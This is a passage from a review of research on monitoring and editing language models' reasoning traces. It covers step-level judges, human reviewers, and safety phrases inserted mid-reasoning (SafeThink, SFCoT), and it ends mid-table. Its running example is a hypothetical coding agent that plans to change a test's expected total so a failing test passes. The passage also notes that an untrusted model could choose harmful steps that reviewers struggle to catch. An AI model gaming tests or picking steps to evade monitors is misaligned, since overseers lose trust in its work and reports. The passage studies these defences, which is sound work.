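This seems to contradict Lanham and colleagues, who found in 2023 that the larger of two models usually relied on its trace less. Both findings can hold because a larger model makes better use of written steps when it needs them, but needs them for fewer tasks. Without written steps, none of the capable models in Xin's test did better than chance on four or more swaps, so they had only the written arrangement to work from. With two swaps, the post-trained Qwen3 models' accuracy without written steps rose from 9% at the smallest size to 58% at the largest.

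*Ceiling of a Task* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this. Replacing a model's whole trace with text that doesn't depend on the trace's content lowers accuracy to the best level a transformer can reach on that task without a trace. Any accuracy above that level must therefore come from the trace's content. Like the working-memory argument, this applies to the whole trace, not to any particular sentence.

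In the list experiment, the model could name Einstein without any written reasoning, yet the planted sentence still removed him, probably because nothing in the request contradicted the hint. A capable model can correct a planted false number by rereading the question and recalculating, but it has nothing to recalculate when the planted sentence states a preference. Most safety edits would change an intention, so the list experiment may be the better guide to them. It is also an easier test, because leaving out one name doesn't stop the model from completing its task, whereas the invoicing agent still has to get a failing test to pass.

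A result in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (Xiong, Qi and colleagues, 2025) also seems to conflict with Jia and Mu's. Xiong and colleagues inserted misleading steps into the traces of six open reasoning models and found more dependence on the steps in MMLU questions than in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. But they also counted it as dependence when a model explicitly corrected the planted step and kept its answer, which Jia and Mu counted as the error failing to spread. Their MMLU questions also all came from global facts, the MMLU subject where planted errors did the most damage for Gemma, at 53.7%. Even when a question requires little reasoning, a model can be unsure enough of the answer to follow a planted step in its trace.

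The models also usually took an inserted step into account more often when Xiong and colleagues presented it as a reconsideration than when it continued the current line of thought. For QwQ-32B on GPQA, the rate for one type of insertion rose from 40% to 69%.

All these tests change the text in a way the model can see. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compared text edits with changes to the model's internal values at the same step, which left the words alone. On lookup puzzles, editing the text switched Qwen3-4B's answer to the predicted one in 88.2% of cases, and changing the internal values did so in 76.9%. Text edits therefore probably overstate how much the original step contributed. The higher figure is still the relevant one for a reviewer, because a reviewer edits text.

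### Reasoning after the answer has formed

Even on a task that needs written reasoning, a model may settle on its answer well before the reasoning ends. Researchers call the remaining steps performative because they read like deliberation but no longer affect the answer.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, looked for this in nine open models on seven reasoning benchmarks. At each step they converted the model's internal values into word probabilities and counted the model as committed once the correct answer's probability passed 30%. They compared this with whether the trace had stated the answer yet, and the two agreed on 61.9% of steps. In 58.0% of the mismatches, the internal signal had already stabilised but the model kept reasoning in text. Replacing the text of steps that fell purely into this group changed accuracy by only 0.2 percentage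 points. The signal tracks correct answers to benchmark questions, so it may not carry over to a decision to cheat.

How early a model settles on its answer depends on the task and the model's size. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal values, to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B partway through a trace. On MMLU, which mostly tests recall, the probes could predict the answer long before another model could tell it from the text. On GPQA, predictions from the probes and from the text improved almost in step for DeepSeek-R1, while GPT-OSS still showed about half the mismatch it had on MMLU. Within the DeepSeek-R1 family, the largest model settled on its MMLU answers earliest.

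The prompt can also drive the result instead of the written steps. Du and colleagues gave a small Qwen3 model 100 stories about personal conflicts and asked whether the narrator was in the wrong. When the prompt didn't suggest a verdict, 58% of the traces contained at least one consequential step. When it did, only 15% contained one, and the model agreed with the suggestion 95% of the time. A failing test that is easy to silence may influence the invoicing agent in the same way.

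Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, located more precisely the point where a model commits to an answer. They took traces where reasoning had improved the result, cut each one after every sentence, made the model answer from there, and recorded its confidence. Confidence usually jumped at a single sentence. In the traces they analysed from OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, the largest jump was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The position of the jump depended mainly on the model. It often came after 13% to 23% of the tokens for Google's Gemma 4, and after 43% to 68% for gpt-oss-20b.

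They then corrupted numbers before or after that sentence in gpt-oss-20b's traces. With 20% of the numbers changed, the model kept its original answer in 61% of runs when the changes came before the sentence and in 95% when they came after. With 50% changed, it did so in 27% and 72% of runs. Text after the sentence therefore still has some influence on the answer, at least when enough of it is corrupted.

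Agents often have to decide whether to take an action, and the evidence is mixed on whether they decide before or during their written reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict from a model's internal values whether it would call a tool, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. When they shifted those values towards the opposite decision, the decision flipped in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the model often rationalised the new choice in its reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) found evidence of a later decision in a model that chooses between acting and abstaining. A probe for the model's decision did no better than reading the text until three quarters of the way through the reasoning, and became nearly perfect only at the end.

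### When to intervene

An intervention is most likely to work between the sentence that sets the plan and the point where the answer forms. With some models, that leaves little time. In a 2,000-token trace, based on figures from Scalena and colleagues, the answer forms around token 260 to 460 for Gemma 4 and 860 to 1,360 for gpt-oss-20b. The model may commit even earlier, because forcing an answer detects commitment only once the model can state the result. In the binary-digits problem, the decision at sentence 13 had already made the right answer likely, although a forced answer at that point would still have been wrong.

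The errors that Jia and Mu planted also led to wrong answers more often when they came earlier. Errors planted a quarter of the way through led to a wrong answer in 33.5% of runs, compared with 27.4% at the halfway point and 22.5% at three quarters. This is partly because an early error can affect more of the later steps. However, a reviewer who acts early has less text to judge by.

Editing the conclusion of a trace, the latest possible edit, does not reliably change the model's answer. Xiong and colleagues changed the conclusions of finished traces and then had the models answer. On GPQA, the 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave the altered conclusion 41% of the time on average, and QwQ-32B did so 20% of the time. On MMLU, the distilled model gave it 82% of the time and QwQ-32B 13%. Like most reasoning models, QwQ-32B had been trained with reinforcement learning on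 problems with checkable answers. A reviewer who notices a problem late will probably do better to cut the trace back to a point before the model committed to an answer than to correct the last sentence.

That point is difficult to find during a live run. Forcing an answer after every sentence takes too much computation, but Scalena and colleagues trained probes that detect the point from the model's internal values. The probes worked well enough to stop reasoning early and save up to 55% of the tokens with little loss of accuracy. A developer could pass this signal to a reviewer. Someone who sees only the text would have to rely on what the developer had measured on similar tasks.

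To measure this for the invoicing agent, the developer could run the task 100 times from the bare prompt, 100 times with $s_1$ to $s_3$ already written, and 100 times with $s_1$ to $s_4$ already written. If the agent changes the test in 20% of the runs that start before $s_4$ and 60% of those that start after it, $s_4$ is the place to cut. If it changes the test in 58% of runs from the bare prompt and 60% of those after $s_4$, resampling alone would barely lower the rate wherever the reviewer cuts, and the developer should test whether inserting a sentence works better.

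## Choosing the step: small models and people as reviewers

A developer can run a task hundreds of times to find out where to cut on similar tasks, but the reviewer of a live run sees $s_4$ once and has to decide before the agent acts. One solution is to do the repeated runs in advance. The developer collects traces, continues from each step many times, labels each step by how its continuations ended, and trains a model to predict those labels from the text. The trained model then has to read each new step only once.

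### What a step score means

A process reward model takes the prompt, the trace so far and the newest step, and returns a score for that step:

$$r_i = R(x, s_1, \dots, s_{i-1}, s_i).$$

An outcome reward model scores a finished response, which is too late for an editor. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of labels for training process reward models. A correctness label records whether a step is sound, and human annotators can supply it. A value label records how likely the model is to reach the right final answer from that step, and usually comes from having the model continue from there many times.

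The two labels can disagree, because a sound step may start a calculation that the model can't finish, and a wrong step may do no harm if the model soon corrects it. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) treats the second case as a flaw in continuation-based labels, and has a model mark a step as incorrect if later reasoning had to repair it. Such repairs are common. *ReasoningFlow* found that the model re-examined its reasoning midway 19.1 times per trace, compared with 6.1 checks of a finished answer, and that the corrected steps were more often right than the originals. The value label is more useful to an editor in this case, since a mistake that the model is about to fix needs no intervention.

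Correctness is also hard to define for steps that follow a mistake. If the invoicing agent misreads a price, every later sum may be correct arithmetic on the wrong number. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) therefore labels prefixes instead of single steps. A prefix counts as wrong if it contains an error, and the judge's task is to find the first one.

ProcessBench, a common test of this skill, contains about 3,500 solutions to mathematics problems in which people marked the first wrong step, or marked the solution as free of errors. As *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) explains, its main score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies. With $a_e$ for the share of flawed solutions where the judge finds the first error, and $a_c$ for the share of correct solutions that it passes, the score is

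$$F = \frac{2\,a_e\,a_c}{a_e + a_c}.$$

A judge that never reports an error scores zero. One that passes 90% of the correct solutions but finds the first error in only 45% of the flawed ones scores 60 out of 100, so a judge with a respectable score can still have a high miss rate.

### Judges that reason before giving a verdict

The simplest process reward model is a classifier that returns a score with no explanation. In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a judge that writes an analysis of each step before giving its verdict. They used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, both to solve mathematics problems and to judge the solutions. They first taught the models to divide their solutions into chunks that each serve one purpose, because splitting at blank lines often separated an equation from the sentence introducing it.

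To label a chunk, they let the model finish the solution 16 times from that point and recorded the share of right answers, $q_i$. The loosest of their three rules calls a chunk good if any continuation succeeds, even if the chunk cut the success rate from 90% to 10%. Another compares the ratio $q_i/q_{i-1}$ with a threshold. The rule that worked best for the larger judge combines the success rate with how much it changed, and calls a chunk good if

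$$q_i + \alpha\left[(1-q_{i-1})^n - (1-q_i)^n\right] > 0.$$

The bracket is the change in the probability that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds, and $\alpha$ weights that change. For example, with $n=4$ and $\alpha=1$, a chunk that lowers the success rate from 50% to 10% scores $0.1 + 0.0625 - 0.6561 \approx -0.49$, so it counts as bad.

These are the ProcessBench scores of judges built from the 7-billion-parameter model:

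| Judge | A chunk is good if | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier | success rate and its change are high enough | 55.6 | 48.7 | 26.4 | 28.3 | 39.7 |
| StepWiser | any continuation succeeds | 61.9 | 61.0 | 48.4 | 43.9 | 53.8 |
| StepWiser | success rate and its change are high enough | 72.4 | 68.3 | 54.4 | 52.4 | 61.9 |

Part of StepWiser's lead comes from its training by reinforcement learning and part from the written analysis. With the ratio rule, the 7-billion-parameter judge scored 60.5 when it wrote the analysis and 47.9 when it didn't. The 1.5-billion-parameter judge gained little from the analysis, scoring 36.2 with it and 34.3 without it.

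The mix of training examples mattered as much. When the researchers didn't balance good and bad chunks, the larger judge's score also fell to 47.9, because it accepted steps too readily. The imbalance was mild, with 56.5% good chunks. A safety reviewer's examples would be far more lopsided, since most steps in most runs are harmless.

Xiong, Zhao and colleagues also had the solving model write a new chunk from the same point whenever the judge rejected one, with up to five attempts. With the ratio rule, the larger model's accuracy on 500 mathematics problems rose from 73.3% to 79.0%, and it discarded about 295 tokens for every 653 it kept. They didn't test models that reason at length before answering, whose traces often run to more than 150 steps when split at blank lines. Labelling the training data for the larger model already took about 14 days on eight A100 processors.

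### Learning to reject bad steps

Sixteen continuations give only a rough estimate of a success rate. Xiong, Liu and colleagues measured this imprecision in *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (October 2026). They define a prefix's recoverability as the probability that the model reaches the right answer when it continues from that prefix. In one trace from Qwen3-14B, estimated recoverability fell from 89% to 19%, but they could not distinguish the drop at any single step from chance.

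The average change per step in that trace was about 5 percentage points. To detect a difference $\delta$ between two success rates near $\mu$ four times out of five, one needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\,\mu(1-\mu)}{\delta^2}$$

continuations on each side of the step. With $\delta = 0.05$ and $\mu = 0.5$, that is about 1,600. Across three reasoning models and five sets of contest problems, 16 continuations per side were enough to resolve only 2.3% to 24.0% of the changes between neighbouring steps. StepWiser's labels can still be useful on average, because its solutions had only about seven chunks each and training combines many noisy labels, but an individual label may well be wrong.

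Xiong, Liu and colleagues therefore compared each prefix with the start of the task. They labelled a step "reject" if it was the first after which recoverability was clearly more than 30% below its starting value. Suppose the model solves a task 80% of the time from the start, so the limit is 56%. If recoverability after four successive steps is 74%, 69%, 62% and 51%, the fourth step gets the "reject" label, although it caused only 11 of the 29 points lost. The researchers labelled earlier steps "accept" if recoverability after them was clearly above the limit, and left later steps unlabelled because the rejected step or those before it may have caused the low recoverability. When they labelled those later steps as bad too, accuracy on Qwen3-14B fell by 7.5 points.

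A label of this kind marks the point where the damage becomes measurable. The damage may have begun well before that, so an editor who cuts at that point may leave the cause in the prefix. Du and colleagues saw a similar gradual decline in a small Qwen3 model in its longer thinking mode. In 59% of the cases it got wrong, the model drifted gradually towards the wrong answer, and in 24% it moved there mostly in a single step.

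The resulting reviewer, called a gate, is a small set of extra weights added to the solving model, which the program switches on only for scoring. Its training included pairs of steps written from the same prefix, one good and one bad. Without such pairs, a gate can score well just by recognising hard problems, which doesn't help it choose between two possible next steps. When the gate rejects a step, the model writes another from the same prefix, with limits of eight attempts per position and 12 rejections per task. The table gives average accuracy over the five sets of problems:

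| Solving model | Left alone | Random rejection | Separate verifier | Trained gate | Tokens with the gate, relative to left alone |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-14B | 54.5% | 54.5% | 56.2% | 64.6% | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 25.1% | 20.9% | 24.8% | 30.5% | 1.40 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 56.7% | 60.3% | 56.3% | 66.8% | 1.28 |

Rejecting steps at random helped only gpt-oss-20b, and by much less than the gate did, so most of the gain depends on choosing the right steps. The separate verifier, the arrangement closest to an outside reviewer, hardly helped.

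A step in this experiment could be up to 2,048 tokens long, which is closer to a page than a sentence. With limits of 256 or 512 tokens, Qwen3-14B did no better than it did without intervention. This favours reviewing longer passages over judging every sentence, as long as the agent cannot act until the review is finished. The invoicing agent's entire trace would fit in one 2,048-token passage.

The gate also shares nearly all its weights with the model it checks. This is convenient for catching mistakes, but a developer who doubts a model's intentions has little reason to trust the same model to judge them.

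### Wrong steps and ill-intended steps

All these judges learned from labels about right and wrong answers. In $s_4$, the invoicing agent writes that it would be quicker to change the expected total in the test, which is true, so a judge looking for errors has no reason to flag it. A value label could be even less helpful. If a run counts as successful when the automatic test passes, nearly every continuation from $s_4$ succeeds, and $s_4$ would get one of the highest value labels in the trace.

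StepWiser's instructions cover only explicit errors in a chunk, so its score of 61.9 does not estimate how often it would catch a plan to cheat. A developer could use the same procedure to measure the share of continuations that end with a changed test file. In the earlier example, that share rises from 20% before $s_4$ to 60% after it, which would mark $s_4$ as a bad step.

This requires someone who can recognise a bad ending, and misconduct that happens often enough to measure. If one continuation in 1,000 ends badly, a batch of 16 has only a 1.6% chance of including one. The developer would probably have to build tasks that elicit misconduct, train the judge on those, and hope that what it learns carries over to ordinary work.

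A developer could also give a small model written criteria, as Liu and colleagues describe for judges that assess text. For example, the developer could ask whether a step proposes changing what a test checks. Answering that takes much less skill than deciding whether a proof is valid. But the list covers only what its author thought of. If the model is asked only about changes to the expected total, it might miss a plan to loosen the test until it tolerates a difference of one cent. Liu and colleagues warn that a judgement can mislead when the criteria omit something important, and that models trained against incomplete criteria can learn to exploit the gaps.

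Intent is also harder to judge than arithmetic. GPT-6 Astra's traces showed that ethical doubt is too common to flag every time, and that explicit decisions to hold back help are too rare to rely on.

### What a weaker reviewer can judge

The evidence suggests that weaker reviewers are worse at judging correctness. Liu and colleagues found that judges that reason in words tend to judge a given kind of problem about as well as they solve it, especially in mathematics and coding. StepWiser's results fit this, as its small judge scored 36.2 and its large one 60.5 under the same rule. Du and colleagues also found that larger models were better at identifying the steps that changed an outcome, though even the best did poorly.

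Skill at checking mathematics may not transfer to other subjects either. *LSR-Ben* (2026) tested 22 models on scientific and logical reasoning in nine subfields and found that they detected errors much less well than in mathematics. Liu and colleagues add that many reward models, classifiers in particular, become less reliable when the subject, difficulty or format of the reasoning changes. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge will be as accurate on a coding agent's trace as it is on contest problems.

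A weak reviewer can partly compensate with tools. *VeryTrace* (2026) translates a trace into a formal language so that a program can check each step where possible, and leaves only the remaining questions to a model. For the invoicing agent, a reviewer less capable than the agent could run the test to confirm $s_1$, search the code for other uses of the function to settle $s_3$, and list the changed files to see whether the agent has touched the test.

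The weaker reviewer should be most likely to catch a bad step when the trace states the plan in plain words, as $s_4$ does, and least likely when only the stronger model can work out why the step is bad. For example, a change to the rounding might pass every test but fail on invoices in another currency. An untrusted model trying to cause harm would have an incentive to choose steps like this, which are harder to catch.

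### Whether people can tell which steps matter

Recognising an influential step is a different skill from recognising a wrong one. Du and colleagues trained models to find the steps that changed the outcome. The models did almost as well as the data allowed on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but found only a small part of what they could have on traces that ended in a right answer. This may be because a harmful mistake is often visible in the text, while a helpful step looks like any other sentence.

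Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested people on a related task in a preregistered study, with the design and analysis fixed in advance. Each of 80 participants, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered the same 50 questions. Each question showed part of a reasoning trace with one sentence marked, and asked which of four earlier sentences had influenced the marked one. Participants answered 29% of the questions correctly on average, compared with 25% expected from guessing, and the best scored 48%. Neither a technical background nor more time on a question made a significant difference.

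Agreement among participants was little help. At least half of them chose the same option on 25 of the 50 questions, and that option was right about 40% of the time. (The August 2025 version of the paper gives 42% in its abstract and 40% in its results.)

The answer key came from removing sentences. The researchers deleted one earlier sentence, $s_c$, kept all the others, and had the model write the target sentence $s_t$ again. With $M$ for the sentence that the model writes next, the earlier sentence counts as an influence if

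$$M(x, s_1, \dots, s_{t-1}) \not\approx M(x, s_1, \dots, s_{c-1}, s_{c+1}, \dots, s_{t-1}),$$

where $\not\approx$ means that the two sentences differ in meaning. The model always picked its most probable token, so chance could not cause a difference. A second model rated the similarity of the old and new sentences from 0 to 10. Ratings up to 2 counted as a change, ratings of 8 or more counted as no change, and the researchers left out everything in between.

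One of their examples shows how this can produce surprising answers. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target sentence gives the length of each sprint as 60 metres. The options include a sentence that restates all the figures and another that reads "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." The second is the right answer. Without it, the model starts its next sentence with "So first, maybe I should find" instead. Deleting the sentence that restates the figures makes no such difference, probably because the figures are also in the question.

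The study therefore measures influence on the next sentence, but an editor needs to know which steps affect the final result. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solved all 15 problems, which were grade-school arithmetic, so many of these influences probably had no effect on the answer. People may be better at seeing that a plan to change a test leads to a changed test. Even so, the finding is another reason not to choose the cutting point by the apparent logic of the text. Participants scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 21% on Qwen3's, so skill at reading one model's reasoning may not transfer to another's.

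### Whether people can find and correct errors

In an experiment published in August 2026, people worked more like editors. Schröppel (2026), in *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, gave 80 participants four school mathematics problems each, with two right and two wrong solutions by Llama 3.3 70B. Participants judged whether each solution was right, and if they thought it was wrong, they wrote feedback at the step where they saw the error. The model then kept the earlier steps and rewrote the rest.

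Of the participants, 43 saw ordinary step-by-step reasoning. The other 37 saw self-contained steps that separated goals, premises and partial results, with links between steps that depended on each other. The results were as follows:

| Measure | Structured steps | Ordinary reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong solutions that feedback turned into right ones | 36% | 60% |
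| Perceived usefulness (1 to 7) | 5.83 | 5.43 |
| Perceived ease of use (1 to 7) | 6.09 | 5.69 |

The differences in the first two rows were not statistically significant, but those in the ratings were. People found the structured version, which was about three times as long, more useful and easier to use, but they didn't do measurably better with it.

Neither group did well, considering that someone who accepted every solution would have judged 50% of them correctly. The correction rates also exclude participants who never recognised a wrong solution (24 of the 37 with structured steps and 19 of the 43 with ordinary reasoning). More than half of all participants therefore missed both wrong solutions, although an adult can solve these problems with pen and paper.

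*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) found a similar gap between preference and performance. Fifty participants compared six formats for reasoning by GPT-5, some of it with planted errors. They preferred formats that set out a plan or divided the problem into parts, but were better at finding errors in a simple chain of steps. They also saw errors in correct reasoning more often when using the formats they preferred. These traces were also short, averaging fewer than four steps.

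People may have more to add in deciding what the model should consider. In *Co-CoT* (Yoo, 2025), a model numbers its steps and asks the user whether to change any before it answers. In the worked example, about how language models can treat minority dialects fairly, the user asks for native speakers to assess the outputs directly. This changes what the evaluation covers but doesn't correct an error. Yoo reports no test with users, and accepts that the method takes effort and is poorly suited to large-scale automated use.

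### Dividing the work between model and person

These results suggest letting software find the passage and a person decide what to do about it. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, ReasonDiag, which splits a trace into sentences and sets aside those that make no checkable claim. It looks up factual claims on the web and uses a logic solver to test whether conclusions follow from their premises. If sources conflict or are missing, it flags the claim, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer errors. A person then examines the flagged steps along with the evidence.

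To help a safety reviewer, the developer could measure before deployment which kinds of steps matter. During a run, ordinary programs would check what they can, such as which files an action is about to change, and a small model would compare each passage with written criteria. The reviewer would see only the flagged passages, quoted exactly, with the lines before them and the reason for the flag. In the invoicing case, they would read $s_4$ next to a note that the planned action changes the expected total. They would then decide whether that was acceptable, without having to find $s_4$ or work out what had led to it.

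The main argument for this arrangement is that people have limited attention. The nine experienced users Chen and colleagues surveyed complained of long, repetitive traces and of losing track of which premise supported which conclusion. Levy and colleagues' participants took a median of 44 seconds per question. At that pace, judging every sentence of a 144-sentence trace, the average length in *Thought Anchors*, would take about an hour and three quarters, while judging three flagged sentences would take just over two minutes. The saving shrinks if the small model flags too many sentences, and even a low false-alarm rate per step adds up over a long trace.

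There is less evidence for the arrangement itself. In interviews with 16 users, Chen and colleagues found that ReasonDiag helped people identify wrong steps and their causes better than reading plain text did, but the system deals with factual and logical errors, not intentions.

A person who sees only flagged passages also can't catch what the small model misses. The developer can estimate how much it misses by having people read a random sample of unflagged passages. Since so many of Schröppel's participants overlooked obvious errors, the sample should include some planted bad steps to measure how many the people miss.

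## Writing a replacement step

After the reviewer rejects $s_4$, someone has to write $s_4'$ and restart the invoicing agent from the changed text. The replacement in the example was "The expected total is right, so the rounding should happen once, after the addition." It states the correct fix, so only someone who understood the bug could write it. Most tested methods use more general text, often a fixed phrase about safety that a program can insert into any trace.

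Most of the experiments also differ from the invoicing case in that the harmful aim comes from the user. The user asks for something like a guide to identity theft, and the edit succeeds if the model refuses, which it has usually had some training to do. The invoicing agent receives an ordinary request and comes up with the bad plan on its own.

### Who can edit a trace

An editor has to read the raw trace while the model is writing it, stop the model, and restart it from a changed version. Anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose parameters are public) on their own hardware can do this, but customers of commercial services usually can't. According to *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention*, most providers of closed models did not support such interventions in 2025. The paper also gives providers a reason to be cautious about offering this access, since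 attackers could use it to insert sentences that get around the model's safety training.

Some models, such as GPT-6 Astra, show summaries instead of the raw trace in their public interface, so a reviewer for one of them has to work for the developer or use a tool the developer provides. Outside researchers test their methods on open models, and most of the safety results below come from models with 32 billion parameters or fewer.

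### One sentence at the start

The simplest edit needs no reviewer. A program inserts a prepared sentence right after the marker that opens the model's reasoning, and the model continues from there. In its main safety test, *Thinking Intervention* used the sentence "I am a helpful, respectful, and honest assistant."

The test set, XSTest, has 200 harmful requests and 250 harmless ones that contain alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). Without the inserted sentence, three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 refused fewer than 20% of the harmful requests. Adding the sentence raised the refusal rate by about 40 percentage points. The two larger models still answered nearly all the harmless requests, and their rate fell by less than 2 points, but the 7-billion-parameter model's fell by more. When the researchers also used a prompt that put safety ahead of other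 goals, the 32-billion-parameter model refused about 75% of the harmful requests and answered about 95% of the harmless ones.

They then varied the edit on the 32-billion-parameter model. Inserting the sentence in the middle or near the end of the trace worked less well, which fits the earlier evidence that models often settle on an answer well before they stop reasoning. A longer, more detailed safety instruction made the model refuse more harmful requests, but also more harmless ones. Writing in the second person instead of the first made almost no difference, so an editor probably doesn't need to imitate the model's voice closely.

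In another variant, a 7-billion-parameter model read the trace and revised it. Of all the variants, this one is closest to having a weaker reviewer edit a stronger model. This variant sometimes did better than the fixed sentence, but the extra computation may make it impractical.

It's not obvious why a sentence should work better in the trace than in the prompt. The researchers looked at attention, a measure of how strongly a model draws on each earlier token, and found that the models drew mostly on their own reasoning while they reasoned. But the advantage isn't universal. SEP, another test set, hides an unrelated instruction in the data that a model has to process. The table shows how often each model ignored it, depending on where the researchers put a reminder to do so:

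| Model | No reminder | In the prompt | In the trace | In both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| R1-Qwen-7B | 57.6% | 57.6% | 60.8% | 62.6% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 34.0% | 38.4% | 38.4% | 41.8% |
| R1-Qwen-32B | 34.8% | 46.2% | 50.2% | 66.4% |
| QwQ-32B | 22.2% | 36.2% | 31.4% | 43.4% |

For QwQ-32B, the reminder worked better in the prompt than in the trace. Putting it in both places worked best for every model. Adding it to the trace changed performance on the main task by less than one point. A developer who can't edit traces can therefore get part of the benefit by putting the reminder in the prompt.

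For the invoicing agent, a standing sentence might be "I should fix the cause of a failing test and leave the test as it is." This would be in the trace before the agent thought of the shortcut, but it would also be there when the test is wrong and the user wants it changed.

### Intervening only after a bad step

A program can instead wait until a step looks unsafe. In February 2026, Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away*, described a method of this kind called SafeThink. They tested it on open models that take images as well as text. At each step, it works as follows:

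1. The model proposes its next reasoning step.
2. Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, scores the trace including that step, on a scale from −1 to 1.
3. If the score is at least 0, the step stays. Otherwise the program discards it, inserts "Wait, think safely", and samples three candidates for a new step.

To find this phrase, the researchers gave GPT-4 examples of unsafe traces and asked it for corrections of one to five tokens. They wanted a phrase that made the next step safe often enough while disturbing the model as little as possible. With $v$ for the phrase, $R$ for the safety score, $\tau$ for the threshold and $\rho$ for the required share of safe steps, the problem is

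$$\min_v\; D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P(\cdot \mid x, s_1,\dots,s_{t-1}, v)\,\big\|\,P(\cdot \mid x, s_1,\dots,s_{t-1})\big)
\quad\text{subject to}\quad
\Pr\big[R(s_t)\ge\tau\big]\ge\rho.$$

The first part measures how far the phrase shifts the model's predictions for the next step. Phrases such as "Wait, think again" left the next steps below the threshold, while phrases that mentioned safety raised them above it. "Wait, think safely" scored highest for safety while shifting the predictions only slightly, and it worked better than resampling the step without any phrase.

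Ghosal and colleagues set a threshold safety score rather than trying to make every step as safe as possible. GPT-4 judged about 90% of responses above the threshold to be safe, so pushing the score higher would have gained little and might have made the model less useful.

The program can also stop intervening early. In tests that limited it to the first few steps, the attacks' success rate fell steeply as the limit rose to two or three steps, then levelled off. One intervention is not always enough. In one example, a user asks how to hide malicious code in a harmless-looking file. After the first "Wait, think safely", the model still discusses the picture as a metaphor for hiding the code, and it declines only after the second.

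Across five models, attacks succeeded 44.0% of the time without protection and 5.3% with SafeThink. Accuracy on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, stayed at 63.5%, and SafeThink added 0.1 to 0.6 seconds to answers that had taken about 7 to 9 seconds. These figures may be somewhat favourable, because the researchers chose the phrase using 500 samples from the same four collections of attacks they used for testing. Mathematics problems are also a poor test of how the method treats harmless requests that look dangerous.

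In *REACT*, a second group (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested an adaptation of SafeThink on a text-only model with 8 billion parameters. They found that 88% of the model's outputs on 273 harmful requests were fully safe with this method, compared with about 29% for the untouched model in their main runs. The model refused just under 6% of 500 everyday instructions with the method and about 5% without it. However, Llama Guard 3 chose the steps to correct and also judged the final outputs, so mistakes it overlooked would have counted as successes. The method needed 15,810 calls to the classifier for 3,669 requests, or about four per request.

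### Safe, uncertain and unsafe steps

With a single threshold, a program treats a slightly doubtful step in the same way as a plainly dangerous one. Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *SFCoT*, use three categories instead. Their score combines a search for sensitive words, a small model's reading of the step, and a check of the step against the rest of the trace:

$$S(s_i) = 0.3\,S_{\text{words}}(s_i) + 0.5\,S_{\text{meaning}}(s_i) + 0.2\,S_{\text{context}}(s_i).$$

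Each part of the score runs from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). If the total is high, the model continues. If it is clearly too low, the program cuts off the reasoning. For steps in between, the program writes several paraphrases and scores each one, on the principle that a safe statement should stay safe however it is worded. If the scores vary too much, the program rewrites the step. If several interventions fail, it gives a warning or another prepared response.

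The weights suit harmful requests better than bad plans. Step $s_4$ contains no sensitive words and sounds harmless in isolation, so it might score 1 on words and 0.9 on meaning. Even if it scored 0 on context, its total would be $0.3 + 0.45 + 0 = 0.75$. The context check is the only part of the score that depends on the surrounding trace, and it can lower the total by at most 0.2.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B with 195 attack prompts. The counts below follow from their percentages:

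| Protection | Successful attacks | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 115 | 59.0% |
| Filter on the final answer | 88 | 45.1% |
| SFCoT without the paraphrase check | 36 | 18.5% |
| SFCoT, cutting instead of rewriting | 27 | 13.8% |
| Full SFCoT | 24 | 12.3% |

Rewriting the uncertain steps stopped only three more attacks than cutting them did. Its main advantage was better answers, which a language model rated 4.6 out of 5, compared with 2.1 for the answers after cutting.

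Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell much more than with SafeThink, by 7.1 points on exam questions, 7.2 on school mathematics and 6.5 on short programming tasks. Pan and colleagues suggest that some of the test questions contained safety risks, but this hardly explains the loss on school mathematics. It seems more likely that the program interrupted harmless steps or that its rewrites damaged calculations. Nearly a quarter of all the steps Pan and colleagues evaluated went to the paraphrase check.

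### The effect on borderline requests

An inserted safety phrase could help a model tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or it could simply make the model refuse more often. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested this with three insertion methods. SafePath puts a short safety sentence at the start of the trace, PSR interrupts the reasoning at intervals for self-reflection, and SafeRemind adds reminders at points where the model seems to be settling on a decision. They used 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless requests. These are the results for SafePath, the method most similar to Thinking Intervention:

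| Model | Harmful requests answered, before → after | Harmless requests refused, before → after |
|---|---:|---:|
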